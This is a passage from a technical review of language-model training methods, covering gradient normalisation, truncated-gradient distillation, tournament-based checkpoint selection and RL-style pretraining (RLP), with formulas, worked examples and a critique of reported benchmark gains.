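That could leave RL with little to learn from on such problems. Clay and colleagues found that RL failed in their film-quotation experiments when the target was too unlikely. They report similar behaviour on a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, where RL with an all-or-nothing reward stalled if the model gave too little probability to complete solutions. Direct Coverage Optimization makes the opposite trade, giving up some pass@1 for better results with many samples. Neither loss has been tested directly with RL.

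### Changing the size of the updates

*The Coverage Principle* keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes how training uses the gradient to update the model. The analysis covers a simplified language model in which the features of the text are fixed and training learns only their weights.

In this model, ordinary stochastic gradient descent can learn slowly when responses are long. The gradient for a response is a sum over its tokens, and for some prompts it grows with the number of tokens, $H$. Those prompts make training unstable unless the learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/H$. Other prompts have small gradients, and at that rate the model needs a number of steps proportional to $H$ to learn them. Chen and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the coverage profile can still be of order $H/(T\log N)$, so doubling the response length can double the number of steps needed.

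Their remedy is to divide each update by roughly its own length. If $\hat g$ is the average gradient of the log probability over a batch of $K$ new examples, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\lambda + \|\hat g\|},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is here a small constant that keeps the division stable. With $\lambda = 1$, gradients of length 100 and 0.1 lead to steps of $0.99\eta$ and $0.09\eta$, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to about elevenfold. The resulting bound on coverage doesn't depend on response length except through the number of tokens that are hard to predict from the preceding text.

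The batches are necessary because normalising single examples can change the direction of training. Suppose one example in ten pushes a parameter up by 9 and the other nine push it down by 1. The average push is zero, but if each push were normalised to the same size, the parameter would keep falling. Averaging over a batch before normalising reduces this bias, though the method then needs more examples than the theory requires for full maximum likelihood.

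It is unclear how much gradient normalisation would change in practice. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, already normalises updates separately for each parameter. Chen and colleagues suggest that Adam may bring a similar benefit but don't prove it, and they don't test gradient normalisation on a real language model or with RL.

Normalisation also can't fix the failure that Wagenmaker and colleagues describe in behaviour cloning for robots, where a small set of demonstrations happens to omit an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If all ten demonstrations show action A, every gradient favours A, and making the updates more equal in size gives the policy no information about the demonstrator's other actions. The theorem for normalised updates also assumes new examples at every step. This is reasonable for large-scale language pretraining but not for training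 repeatedly on a few demonstrations.

### Truncated gradients for distillation

More is possible in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model whose next-token probabilities are available. At each token, training can compute the KL divergence $\epsilon_h$ between the teacher's and the student's predictions. Chen and colleagues add these up along the response and stop learning from it once the total reaches $\log N$. The gradient for token $h$ gets the weight

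$$\alpha_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j \leq h}\epsilon_j \leq \log N, \\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } \sum_{j<h}\epsilon_j > \log N, \\[2pt] \dfrac{\log N - \sum_{j<h}\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_h} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For $N=64$, the limit is 4.16. If four tokens have divergences of 1, 2, 3 and 1, their weights are 1, 1, 0.39 and 0.

Once the student underweights a response by a factor of $N$, the coverage profile counts it as uncovered, and further errors in that response don't change the profile. Truncation similarly stops one very poor response from dominating an update.

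For the simplified language model, truncation gives the same guarantee as full maximum likelihood and doesn't need the large batches that normalisation does. This is also a theorem, without RL experiments to support it.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

A developer who doesn't want to change training can still change how to choose a checkpoint. The coverage profile would be a natural criterion, but it depends on the unknown data distribution. Chen and colleagues use the other checkpoints as a substitute. For two checkpoints $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and $n$ held-out examples, they compute the share of recorded responses to which $\pi'$ gives at least $N$ times as much probability as $\pi$:

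$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_N(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{i : \frac{\pi'(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)} \geq N\Big\}\Big| .$$

They then choose the checkpoint whose worst result against any rival is smallest:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_N(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

Suppose models A and B from the earlier example are the middle and late checkpoints of one run. The middle checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on common prompts and 0.05 on rare ones, and the late checkpoint gives 0.9 and 0.0005. An early checkpoint gives 0.04 on both. Common prompts make up 90% of the held-out examples, and $N=10$.

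| Checkpoint | Held-out loss | Share lost to early | Share lost to middle | Share lost to late | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.219 | – | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Middle | 0.923 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Late | 0.855 | 10% | 10% | – | 10% |

The late checkpoint has the lowest loss, but both other checkpoints assign at least ten times as much probability to the right answers on rare prompts. Neither of the others exceeds the middle checkpoint by a factor of ten on any prompt, so the tournament selects the middle checkpoint.

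A rival model can stand in for the data distribution because it can only rarely give real data far more probability than the data distribution does. For a response drawn from the data, the chance that a rival gives it at least $N$ times its true probability is at most $1/N$. So if a rival gives at least $N$ times the checkpoint's probability on much more than $1/N$ of the examples, the checkpoint is probably missing something real in the data.

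The theorem allows the chosen checkpoint to be somewhat worse than the best one. With $N=100$, for example, it can bound the chosen checkpoint's coverage profile at 1,000 by the best checkpoint's profile at 10, plus 0.1 and a sampling error, up to constant factors. Unlike the guarantee for maximum likelihood, the theorem doesn't require any of the models to match the data distribution. A second version of the tournament removes the 0.1 term by also sampling responses from the models, but it requires one of the checkpoints to be close to the data distribution on every response.

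In the first graph-search experiment, the checkpoint that won the tournament had a better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence, although all the checkpoints scored close to 1. Chen and colleagues propose using the method to choose a starting point for RL but haven't tested this.

A tournament between checkpoints would take little compute to test, since each checkpoint scores the held-out responses only once, whereas pass@64 requires 64 new samples per problem. Long responses could be a problem, because a gap of only 0.01 in per-token loss typically becomes a factor of about 148 in probability over 500 tokens. With $N=64$, the model with the higher loss would then lose on most examples even if both models found right answers equally often. A tournament also can't detect a gap that every checkpoint shares.

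### Rewarding useful reasoning during pretraining

Another approach brings RL into the last part of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues did this by running ordinary RL on early checkpoints, which requires problems with answers that a program can check. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that works on any text. Before predicting the next token $x$ in a context $s$, the model writes a short chain of reasoning $c$. The reward is the amount by which the reasoning raises the log probability of the token that actually comes next:

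$$r(c) = \log \frac{\pi(x \mid s, c)}{\bar\pi(x \mid s)} .$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.4 after reasoning, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. As in GRPO, the model learns by comparing a group of samples, which here are chains of reasoning for the same context. Because the reward varies with the right token's probability, a group can provide a learning signal even when none of its chains makes that token likely.

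The expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy compared with the copy, so this method still rewards better prediction. But the model learns to predict by reasoning, and the updates apply only to the reasoning tokens.

The researchers applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general text, and compared the result with the original model and with a version given ordinary pretraining on the same text. All three models then went through the same SFT and the same RL on mathematics. The researchers also applied RLP to a partly trained 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

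| Model | Before SFT and RL | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

RLP still had the highest averages after later training, but its lead over the original Qwen model fell from 5.7 points to 3.2, and its lead on Nemotron fell from 18.5 to 2.8. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the gains compound with later training, which taught the other models much of what RLP had taught earlier. On Nemotron's science benchmarks, RLP finished 5.6 points ahead when the researchers took a single greedy answer, but 2.0 points behind when they averaged over four runs.

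The experiment shows that RL-style pretraining can improve a model's scores after SFT and RL, but not that it makes RL more effective. The paper doesn't report scores between SFT and RL, so some or all of the remaining lead could have existed before RL began. It also doesn't report pass@k at large $k$, which would show whether RLP improves coverage.

RLP also uses far more computation per token of text than ordinary pretraining, because the model writes out its reasoning. The comparison after RL matched the amount of text, so part of RLP's final lead may come from the extra computation. In a separate test with equal computation, ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much text and still scored lower, at 38.0 against 43.4, but that test stopped before SFT and RL.
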